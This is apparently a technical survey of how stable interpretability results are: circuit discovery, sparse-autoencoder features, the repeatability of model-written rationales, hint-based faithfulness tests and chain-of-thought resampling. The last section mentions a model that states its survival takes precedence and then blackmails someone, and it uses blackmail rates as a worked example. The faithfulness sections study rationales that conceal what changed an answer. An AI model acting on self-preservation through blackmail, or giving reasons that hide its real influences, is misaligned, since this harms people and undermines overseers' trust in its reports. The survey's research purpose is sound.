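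Patching 30,000 connections one by one for every prompt takes too long, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between each connection's clean and corrupted signals by the gradient of $M$, the rate at which $M$ changes with the signal. Networks are not linear, so an estimate based on the gradient at a single point can be inaccurate. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

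The search then averages each connection's score over a dataset of prompt pairs, ranks the connections by absolute score, keeps the top $n$ and removes any that lead nowhere. To check the resulting circuit, the researcher patches everything outside it and tests whether it still gives the full model's answers.

Because of the cut-off at $n$, small changes in scores can change which connections are in the circuit. As with SHAP scores, noise can make two connections with nearly equal scores swap ranks from one run to the next, and many connections may have scores close to the cut-off. If other connections with nearly equal scores replace five of the 20 in a circuit, the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 15/25, or 0.60, although no score has changed much.

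### Changing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions. They used IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than, where the model must complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

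The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 with bootstrapped prompts, 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. At these values, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14, 18 and 18 connections. The paraphrase figure excludes SVA, whose prompts were not paraphrased. For the five combinations of model and task tested with all three procedures, the means were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

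Bootstrap samples agree much less than fresh datasets do, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. The gap is odd because sampling theory doesn't predict it. If a connection's score has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, the difference between its averages in two fresh datasets of $n$ prompts has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The variance is almost exactly the same for two bootstrap samples of one dataset of the same size, even after accounting for the prompts that each sample repeats or omits.

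The detailed results suggest that the two procedures used different prompts. *Circuit error* in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, fresh datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
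| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 69% | 22% |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 21% | 18% |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 75% | 74% |

Resampling one population of prompts in two ways should not change the average error from 66% to 15%, as happens for Llama on IOI. For IOI and Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues had both a published dataset and a program that generates new prompts. They probably bootstrapped the published dataset and used the program to draw fresh ones. For SVA they used only a generator, and the gap in overlap is small. Different prompts can't be the whole explanation, because on Greater-Than the two methods give similar errors but different overlaps. Larger generated datasets would explain that pattern. Bootstrapping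 a generated dataset of the same size would show whether bootstrapping itself exposes more instability than new data would. Until someone runs that test, 0.561 is weak evidence that it does.

### Better scores

Some of the noise comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement for EAP-IG called CEAP, which uses a quantity known as *conductance*. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. Let $a_k$ be the signal on a connection at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of $M$ with respect to it. The two scores are

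$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the signal moved during that step.

Wu and colleagues show why this matters with an example from a proof. Over three equal stretches of the path, one signal moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its movement changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second signal moves by 1 in each stretch with a constant gradient of 1/3, and both methods correctly score it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first signal above the second, although patching the second would change the output more. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which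 doesn't affect their order.) Wu and colleagues prove that conductance never produces this error when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks mix their signals in more complicated ways, so the theorem supports CEAP but doesn't guarantee correct rankings.

Researchers compared the stability of circuits found by CEAP and EAP-IG in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each prompt template. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. CEAP therefore reduces one source of noise, but its circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the full model's behaviour.

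### Changing the wording

The two papers appear to contradict each other on the effect of paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

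Both results can hold because the circuits describe different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before choosing connections, while Wu and colleagues chose connections for each prompt. Suppose prompts from template A rely on connections 1 to 10 and prompts from template B on connections 11 to 20, all equally strongly. Circuits for single prompts have an overlap of 1 within a template and 0 between templates. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, all 20 connections have the same average score, and a search that keeps the top 20 returns the same circuit every time, but this circuit is twice as large as the one any single prompt uses. A search that keeps only ten would return A's circuit or B's, depending on which template is more common in the sample.

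The tasks also differ. The near-zero overlap comes from SVA, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase, and the SVA templates vary in structure as well as wording. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, while in other templates a phrase separates the noun from the verb, so a model might well use different connections to find the noun.

The effect is weaker on other tasks. On Greater-Than, where the templates seem to differ only in a digit of the start year, Wu and colleagues describe most of the circuits as a continuum without clear groups. On two computer-code tasks, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.42 in ordinary models. Random circuits of that size, about 5% of all connections, would overlap by about 0.03.

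Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used a different method, which extracts a circuit from a single run of the model without patching, and also found that IOI circuits cluster by prompt structure. The clusters correspond to different mechanisms for identifying the right name. Circuits therefore depend on wording under methods other than EAP-IG and CEAP too, though near-zero overlap may be specific to SVA.

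Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their data allow a less pessimistic reading. They list 30 SVA templates, yet the prompts fell into only two clearly separated groups, so a model might handle many wordings with a few circuits. But nobody knows in advance which circuit a new wording will use, and applying the wrong one can reverse the model's output. In one test, they applied a circuit found on a prompt about senators to a prompt about teachers. The full model gave the intended verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the opposite form, but with the senators circuit in place, the opposite form's probability was 0.22 higher. The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 connections and an overlap of 0.13, far above the 0.01 expected by chance.

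For example, a claim about how a model refuses requests would have the same problem if its evidence came from one template. To cover new wordings, the analyst has to resample whole templates, not only the prompts within them.

Training models to have fewer connections does not seem to help. Wu and colleagues examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of remaining weights fell, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The overlap may have risen only because the circuits had fewer connections to draw from.

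### Faithfulness scores for single prompts

A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on average can score very badly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues measure this with *unfaithfulness*,

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in $M$ between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0. For one SVA prompt, $U$ was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit, which makes little sense if adding connections should improve the match.

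Their explanation is that $U$ divides by $Q_{\text{model}}$, which is close to zero for some prompts. Suppose the model's shift is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06 on one prompt, while the model's is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.40 on another. Then $U$ is 5 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, although the circuit's absolute error is twice as large on the second. The data fit this explanation, since prompts with extreme $U$ tended to have a small $Q_{\text{model}}$, and the absolute error generally grew with $Q_{\text{model}}$.

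Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign on these grounds. They are right about the extreme values, but part of the shortfall is real. They found that on prompts where the model's response is weak, importance is spread more evenly over many connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. The argument also doesn't apply to transfer between templates. In the senators and teachers example, the absolute error was 0.34, nearly three times the preference that the circuit should have reproduced.

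The score also depends on how it is averaged. In the example with shifts of 0.01 and 0.50, the mean of the two $U$ scores is 2.6. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the shifts before dividing, which gives $|1-0.46/0.51|$, or 0.10. This keeps prompts with small shifts from dominating, but it also lets the circuit's overshoot on the first prompt cancel part of its undershoot on the second. Reporting the average absolute error as well would reveal the cancellation.

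### Different circuits, equally good

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, such as the EAP variant, the way of combining scores across prompts and the kind of corruption. They compared the resulting circuits with the *median circuit*, the one closest to the others, and found that some overlaps were below 0.1.

A low overlap can mean that one circuit contains the other or that the two share almost no connections. For Llama on IOI, one setting returned 448 connections against seven in the median circuit, with a Jaccard index of 0.016. That index equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains all seven. The settings differed in how many connections they kept, not in which ones they ranked as most important. For GPT-2 small on the same task, one setting found 20 connections and another found five, and the index of 0.042 implies that they shared only one. Their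 errors were 11% and 10%. On SVA, a circuit with a single connection had an error of 6%, and a circuit of 21 connections that did not include it had an error of 5%.

These cases suggest *non-identifiability*, which means that several incompatible explanations satisfy the criteria equally well. Unlike instability, it can persist as the number of prompts grows. With more prompts, the average scores converge and a given method eventually returns the same circuit every time, barring exact ties, so its Jaccard index under resampling approaches 1. Another method may converge just as reliably on a different circuit with the same error, and adding prompts will not give a reason to prefer either circuit.

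Researchers would need a test on which the circuits behave differently to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues follow common practice and evaluate each circuit on the prompts used to find it, which is a weak test. Two circuits that agree on those prompts might differ on new prompts or interventions. Each circuit can produce most of the model's answers in isolation, so without a better test there is no more reason to call one the mechanism than the other.

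### A threshold for reporting

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers bootstrap their prompts and report the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, along with how much the circuit error varies. A reader might set a threshold, such as a mean index above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped, only GPT-2 small on SVA would meet it. Its circuit consists of one connection, which leaves little room for partial disagreement.

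Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their connections, so about 2 of every 20 connections in each circuit can differ, or about 110 of every 1,000. The mean index can also be high when bootstrap samples produce two very different circuits. If 90% of samples give one circuit and 10% give a completely different one, two random samples agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2$, so the mean index is 0.82 and the circuit passes. The overlaps for GPT-2 small had several separate peaks, so this is a realistic concern. With 10,000 bootstrap samples instead of 100, the estimate of the mean would be more precise but still wouldn't reveal the second circuit.

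A high index also doesn't show that a circuit is faithful. With fresh datasets, the Llama circuits for SVA had an overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts with random noise, high noise levels made the circuits more stable but less accurate. A threshold of this kind is useful for rejecting circuits that depend on the particular sample, provided the researcher also reports the circuit's size, its error on new prompts and the results under other settings.

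Reporting how often each connection appears would be more informative than reporting one average. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build a circuit from such frequencies. They run the search on 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts, dropping each prompt with probability $p$. They keep a connection only if they have 99.9% confidence that the search would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible subsamples.

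This rule guarantees that changing $r$ prompts shifts a connection's selection frequency by at most $1-p^r$, because a random subsample omits all $r$ prompts with probability $p^r$ and is then unaffected. With the default values for image models, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, a connection selected in just over 95% of subsamples would still be selected in at least 55% after one prompt changes. The guarantee therefore preserves a majority, but it doesn't ensure that the frequency stays above 95%. To keep a majority after five changes at the same $\tau$, each subsample must omit about 89% of the prompts, which requires a large dataset.

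On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer connections on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Many of the connections EAP-IG includes are evidently unstable and unnecessary. The guarantee covers changes to a few prompts under one search method. It does not cover a new template, which changes every prompt, or a new scoring method, which changes the search itself.

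### Features that depend on the seed

In some circuits, the components are *features* that researchers extract from the network with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second, smaller network learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few of them. A researcher may find that one direction is active mainly in text about deception, for example, and name it "deception". The autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so changing the random seed may change the dictionary.

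In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up the network's states but should not be read as a list of the features the model uses.

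*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. This percentage and Paulo and Belrose's do not measure the same quantity, because the language model and the dictionary size both differ. The share of stable features also depends on the chosen threshold, and a stricter one lowers it.

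The average includes two very different groups of features. About 52% were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The split depends on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number active, the ReLU version penalises activity in general, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
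|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more dependent on the seed than ReLU. The ReLU dictionary is the most stable in the table but rebuilds the network's states least accurately, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose it. Training the TopK version longer, on ten times the usual amount of data, did not eliminate unstable features either; their share levelled off at about 8%.

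Removing unstable features does little damage on average. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features, removing unstable ones worsened the language model's text predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. But they are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable features, and an average over ordinary text would hardly show the effect of a feature that matters only in unusual situations. A researcher making a safety claim about rare behaviour would have to test the feature on that behaviour.

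Taken together, the unstable features from one seed span nearly the same region of the network's state space as those from another, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they found in the plane changed with the seed, and those features reappeared only about 25% of the time. This is another case of non-identifiability, because different sets of axes can describe the same plane equally well. In such cases, a claim about the region is easier to defend than a claim about any one direction in it. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

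Features need this kind of check even when their descriptions are convincing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

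## The reasons a model writes: do they repeat, and can their faithfulness be scored?

Finding a circuit requires access to a model's internal connections, which outside evaluators often lack. But anyone who can use a model can ask for its reasons, and it will usually write some. These reasons are sampled text, so two runs of the same prompt rarely produce the same words. Before measuring whether the reasons repeat, a researcher has to decide which differences between two texts matter.

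### New reasons, old reasons and new words

Suppose a model flags a message as dangerous because the message asks for a password. On a second run, the model may give the same answer for a different reason, such as a threat in the last line. It may describe the password request just as before but call the message harmless. Or it may flag the message for "seeking login details", which is the same reason in different words.

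Resampling a model can change the reason it gives for an answer, which matters to an engineer who has adjusted a filter based on the earlier reason. If the model gives the same reason for opposite answers, that reason doesn't explain why it chose either of them. A change in wording is harmless when the reason stays the same, but a simple text comparison still counts it as a change.

One way to separate wording from content is to make the model choose its reasons from a fixed list. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models either to recommend a financial advisor or to rate the risk of a prompt, and to name the three factors that most influenced the decision. When models named the factors in their own words, 93% of the positions in their three-factor lists changed between repeated queries in the advisor task, and 86% in the risk task. When models had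 to choose from a fixed list, about 24% changed in each task.

So most of the apparent instability was probably rewording. Even the 24% may overstate how often the reasons changed, because the measure compares the lists position by position. If a model swaps its first and second factors, two of the three positions change even though the factors are the same. A fixed list of names can also hide real changes, since two different reasons may fall under one name.

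Fixed names made the reasons more repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. Pawar and colleagues changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the model's decision changed. In 57.6% of advisor responses, at least one factor the model had not named affected the decision more often than the weakest of the three it had named. This test is somewhat biased against the models because it compares the highest of 15 scores, each based on only three trials, with the lowest of three.

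Researchers often compare whole free-text rationales by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, tested this method on correct answers to the same questions in seven languages. They also calculated a step-level score, which matches each step of one rationale with the most similar step of the other. Bilingual raters judged whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 English-Chinese and 60 English-Spanish pairs. Their judgements correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 with the step-level score, but at −0.07 and 0.03 with whole-text similarity.

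Whole-text embeddings seem to capture a rationale's subject more than its argument. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can even place contradictory claims close together. It instead splits each rationale into separate claims and has a second model estimate whether each claim implies its counterpart. Using a language model to compare whole rationales has its own bias. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a model given the same instructions as the human raters never chose the label "substantially different".

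The weakness of embeddings matters for claims that models give the same reasons for opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, showed eight models documents that contradicted known facts and asked them to reason step by step. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. The average similarity between the two rationales was 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers matched and 0.14 when the rationales were about different questions. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the stated reasoning hardly depends on the decision.

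One of the paper's examples suggests a different reading. A document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two rationales for opposite answers. Both mentioned his comet and his guitar teaching, and their embedding similarity was 0.92. But one added that another person of that name might be a politician, while the other said that the claim did not fit what the model knew. These were the stated reasons for the opposite answers, yet they barely affected the similarity score. The study also deleted phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the texts, which could remove the deciding reason when the question is whether to trust a document. The opposite answers came from changes of prompt, so the study doesn't show how often resampling from one prompt would produce them.

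### Asking the same model again

When a model is sampled repeatedly, the consistency of its reasons depends on the subject and the temperature. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten arguments per question at temperature 0.9 and compared how the arguments ranked values. The rankings agreed more on everyday moral dilemmas than on social issues such as crime and technology. *LIFT* (2025) asked a model tuned to predict truck-driving risk to name the main risk factors, ten times at each of several temperatures. Below 0.6, the model's rankings varied less than a random forest's did over ten trials, but low temperatures make almost any output more repeatable.

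In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) held the answer fixed and sampled five explanations of it at temperature 0.7. They calculated how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation, then took the rank correlation between the two. A high correlation means the explanation draws on the same words as the answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions, the mean correlation was 0.42. It averaged 0.34 for the worst explanation of each question and 0.49 for the best. These figures come from a gradient-based attribution method that makes no random draws, so the differences are due to the explanations themselves. With LIME, the gap was wider, from 0.05 to 0.32, but LIME's own noise accounts for part of it.

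A stable average can hide this variation. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 0.15 implies a standard deviation of about 0.066 for one explanation. The average over 1,000 questions, with one explanation each, would have a standard deviation of only $0.066/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.002. A researcher could therefore rerun the benchmark, get almost the same average and conclude that the explanations are stable. But a user who asks twice about one answer may still get a good explanation and then a poor one.

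All five explanations are about the same answer, so the argument that rationales from separate runs can differ and still be faithful doesn't apply here. Each explanation might give part of the truth, but if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Changing the request can also change the explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to explain why two database records did or did not describe the same thing. Different prompts often produced conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant a task was, and then used a tool that added words to the conversation but changed nothing about the task. All four models then gave lower ratings, and Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 4.00 to 2.55. Rerunning the same conversation would not reveal this effect.

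### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A *counterfactual* explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the answer, such as "with a blood pressure of 110, I would have predicted low risk". Researchers can test it by making the change and asking the model again in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way on three small datasets in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Each dataset contained every possible combination of a few features, such as age and education, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

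When the researchers asked only for an input that would flip the prediction, the models' suggestions nearly always worked but changed far more than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

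Mayne and colleagues then tested 20 rewordings of each request with Llama 3.3 70B on the house-price data. The results varied only slightly, and no rewording produced counterfactuals that both worked and were close to the smallest possible. They also ran the experiment at temperature 1 instead of 0. For the six models that allow both settings, the share of working counterfactuals changed by less than five percentage points in 33 of 36 comparisons.

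The two largest changes were 13.7 points, for DeepSeek-R1 32B on house prices, and 12.8 points, for Gemma 2 27B on income. With at least 1,600 inputs in each dataset, resampling alone would rarely move the share by more than three points, so temperature probably had an effect in both cases.

These averages don't show whether individual explanations repeat. For Llama on the income data, 15.2% of the minimal counterfactuals worked at temperature 0 and 15.5% at temperature 1, but the inputs that succeeded may have been the same both times or mostly different. If every input had a 15.5% chance of success on each run, the outcome would differ between two runs for 26% of inputs, while the average stayed the same. Two counterfactuals that both work can also give different reasons. For example, one might reduce a house's floor area and the other remove a bedroom. To measure how often the reasons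 repeat, researchers would need to sample several counterfactuals for each input and compare the features they change.

Mayne and colleagues ran one test on individual cases. They kept the counterfactuals fixed and reworded the prediction question 50 times at temperature 1. Of the counterfactuals that had failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so unstable predictions did not cause most of the failures.

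Swapping synonyms in a request for an explanation may matter less than changing the procedure it prescribes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own predictions. Telling a model to identify the key evidence before editing led to smaller edits that overlapped more with the evidence human annotators had marked, which made the explanations look better to people. However, these edits flipped the prediction less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the model.

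### The hint test

For ordinary rationales, researchers often measure faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model admits to it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's suggestion or a claim that the model had chosen that answer earlier. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether the rationale acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases that did. (Whether the other reasons in the text caused the answer is a separate question, which requires regenerating the reasoning.)

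The test assumes that the hint caused the switch, but a model may also switch by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this kind of randomness undermines many faithfulness tests. Suppose 25% of answers move to the hinted option, but 5% would have moved there on a rerun without the hint. One in five of the switches would be accidental, and a rationale that didn't mention the hint in those cases would not be unfaithful. Young reduced this problem by using temperature 0 and a fixed seed. At higher temperatures, researchers would need to rerun the original prompt to measure how often answers switch by chance.

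The result also depends on where researchers look for an acknowledgement. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to users.

### Three faithfulness rates from the same cases

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search with 38 patterns rated 74.4% of the rationales faithful. A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% faithful.

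The keyword classifier's figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by hint type averages to 81.9% instead. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent throughout, so comparing those two is safer.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how often two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned its labels independently at its own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

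| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Faithful by pipeline only | Faithful by Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (2,034 cases) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (650) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (1,531) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader (2,829) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical (3,232) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

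A conventional interval for any of the overall rates gives no sign of this disagreement. For the pipeline, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.826 \times 0.174}{10{,}276}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points either way. For Sonnet it is 0.9 points. Both margins take the classifier as fixed. With a hundred times as many cases, they would fall below 0.1 points and the gap would still be about 12.9 points. The margins are also too small for a claim about new questions, because the 10,276 cases reuse the same 498.

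Young recommends reporting the range across classifiers. A report could state that the pipeline rated 82.6% of rationales faithful (95% interval 81.9% to 83.3%) and Sonnet rated 69.7% faithful (68.8% to 70.6%), and include the instructions given to each. It could also give an interval for the gap. The pipeline rated 2,046 cases faithful that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet rated 722 faithful that the pipeline did not, which gives a gap of 12.9 points with a margin of about 1.0.

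Merging the two intervals into one from 68.8% to 83.3% would be an acceptable way to describe the range, but the result would not be a 95% confidence interval, because the classifiers are not a random sample of possible definitions. Another reasonable definition could give a rate outside the range.

### Different definitions or different errors?

According to Young, the classifiers disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a rationale mentions that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and then states that it also arrives at B. The keyword search classifies the rationale as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible.

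The right standard depends on the claim. The rate of mentions shows how often a reader could spot the hint. Checking whether the model's explanation discloses what changed its answer requires the stricter standard, since the model in this example gave a different answer without the professor's hint.

The sycophancy results support this explanation. The pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 rationales that Sonnet rated faithful, as we would expect if Sonnet applied a stricter version of the same test. The kappa of 0.06 makes the disagreement look more random than it is. Because the pipeline accepted 97.3% of cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, kappa could not exceed about 0.064, however closely their judgements were related.

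A difference in strictness alone can't explain why the classifiers disagree on grader hints. Their rates differ by only 2.9 points, yet they disagree on 543 of 2,829 cases, with many in each direction. At least one must be making errors or applying a criterion that isn't simply stricter or looser than the other's. Young had no human labels to determine which, and correcting a rate for a judge's errors requires them.

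Another study suggests that clearer instructions could remove much of this kind of disagreement. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages whether a model had noticed a key detail of a maths problem and then dropped or misused it. The kappa between Sonnet and a second group of speakers was 0.147. When Sonnet received the human raters' exact instructions, kappa rose to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two groups of speakers. Nobody has reported the same experiment for Young's classifiers.

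Published faithfulness rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same classifier with the same instructions. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's pipeline gives 94.8% and Sonnet gives 74.8%, while Young cites 39% from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. That study also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the model's faithfulness changed. Studies may also measure something other than acknowledgement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help other models predict a model's behaviour, and finds that the best ones correct about a third of wrong predictions.

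Using the same classifier for every model makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking may still depend on the choice of classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Some comparisons hold under both classifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 97.6% under the pipeline and 89.9% under Sonnet, far above Seed-1.6-Flash at 37.1% and 39.7%. If researchers publish the models' rationales, others can relabel them to check whether a ranking holds. Labelling all 10,276 cases with Sonnet cost Young $48.99.

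## Testing a stated reason by regenerating the chain of thought

The hint test doesn't show whether the reasons a model gives affected its answer. A model may write "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then blackmail someone, but it might have done the same without that sentence. We can't tell from a single chain of thought, because there is nothing to compare it with.

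A sentence can regularly appear alongside a decision without influencing it. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a model screened résumés, and 99% of the chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. The sentence had almost no effect, because the text before it had already determined the answer. To measure a sentence's effect, researchers have to change it and see whether the outcomes change.

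### Cutting the chain and regenerating

The basic method comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. To test sentence $S_i$, the researcher collects two sets of continuations. For the first, the model receives the chain up to and including $S_i$ and writes the rest 100 times. For the second, it receives only the text before $S_i$ and writes a new sentence $T_i$ followed by a new ending, again 100 times. Some of the new sentences repeat $S_i$ in other words, so the researcher discards those whose embeddings are too similar to it. The *importance* of $S_i$ is the difference between the two distributions of outcomes:

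$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when $S_i$ stays, $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the model replaces it, and $\not\approx$ means "not similar to". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over outcomes $a$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

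The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If 60% of continuations end in blackmail with the sentence and 40% without it, the divergence is 0.08. If the rate without the sentence is 57% instead, the divergence is about 0.002.

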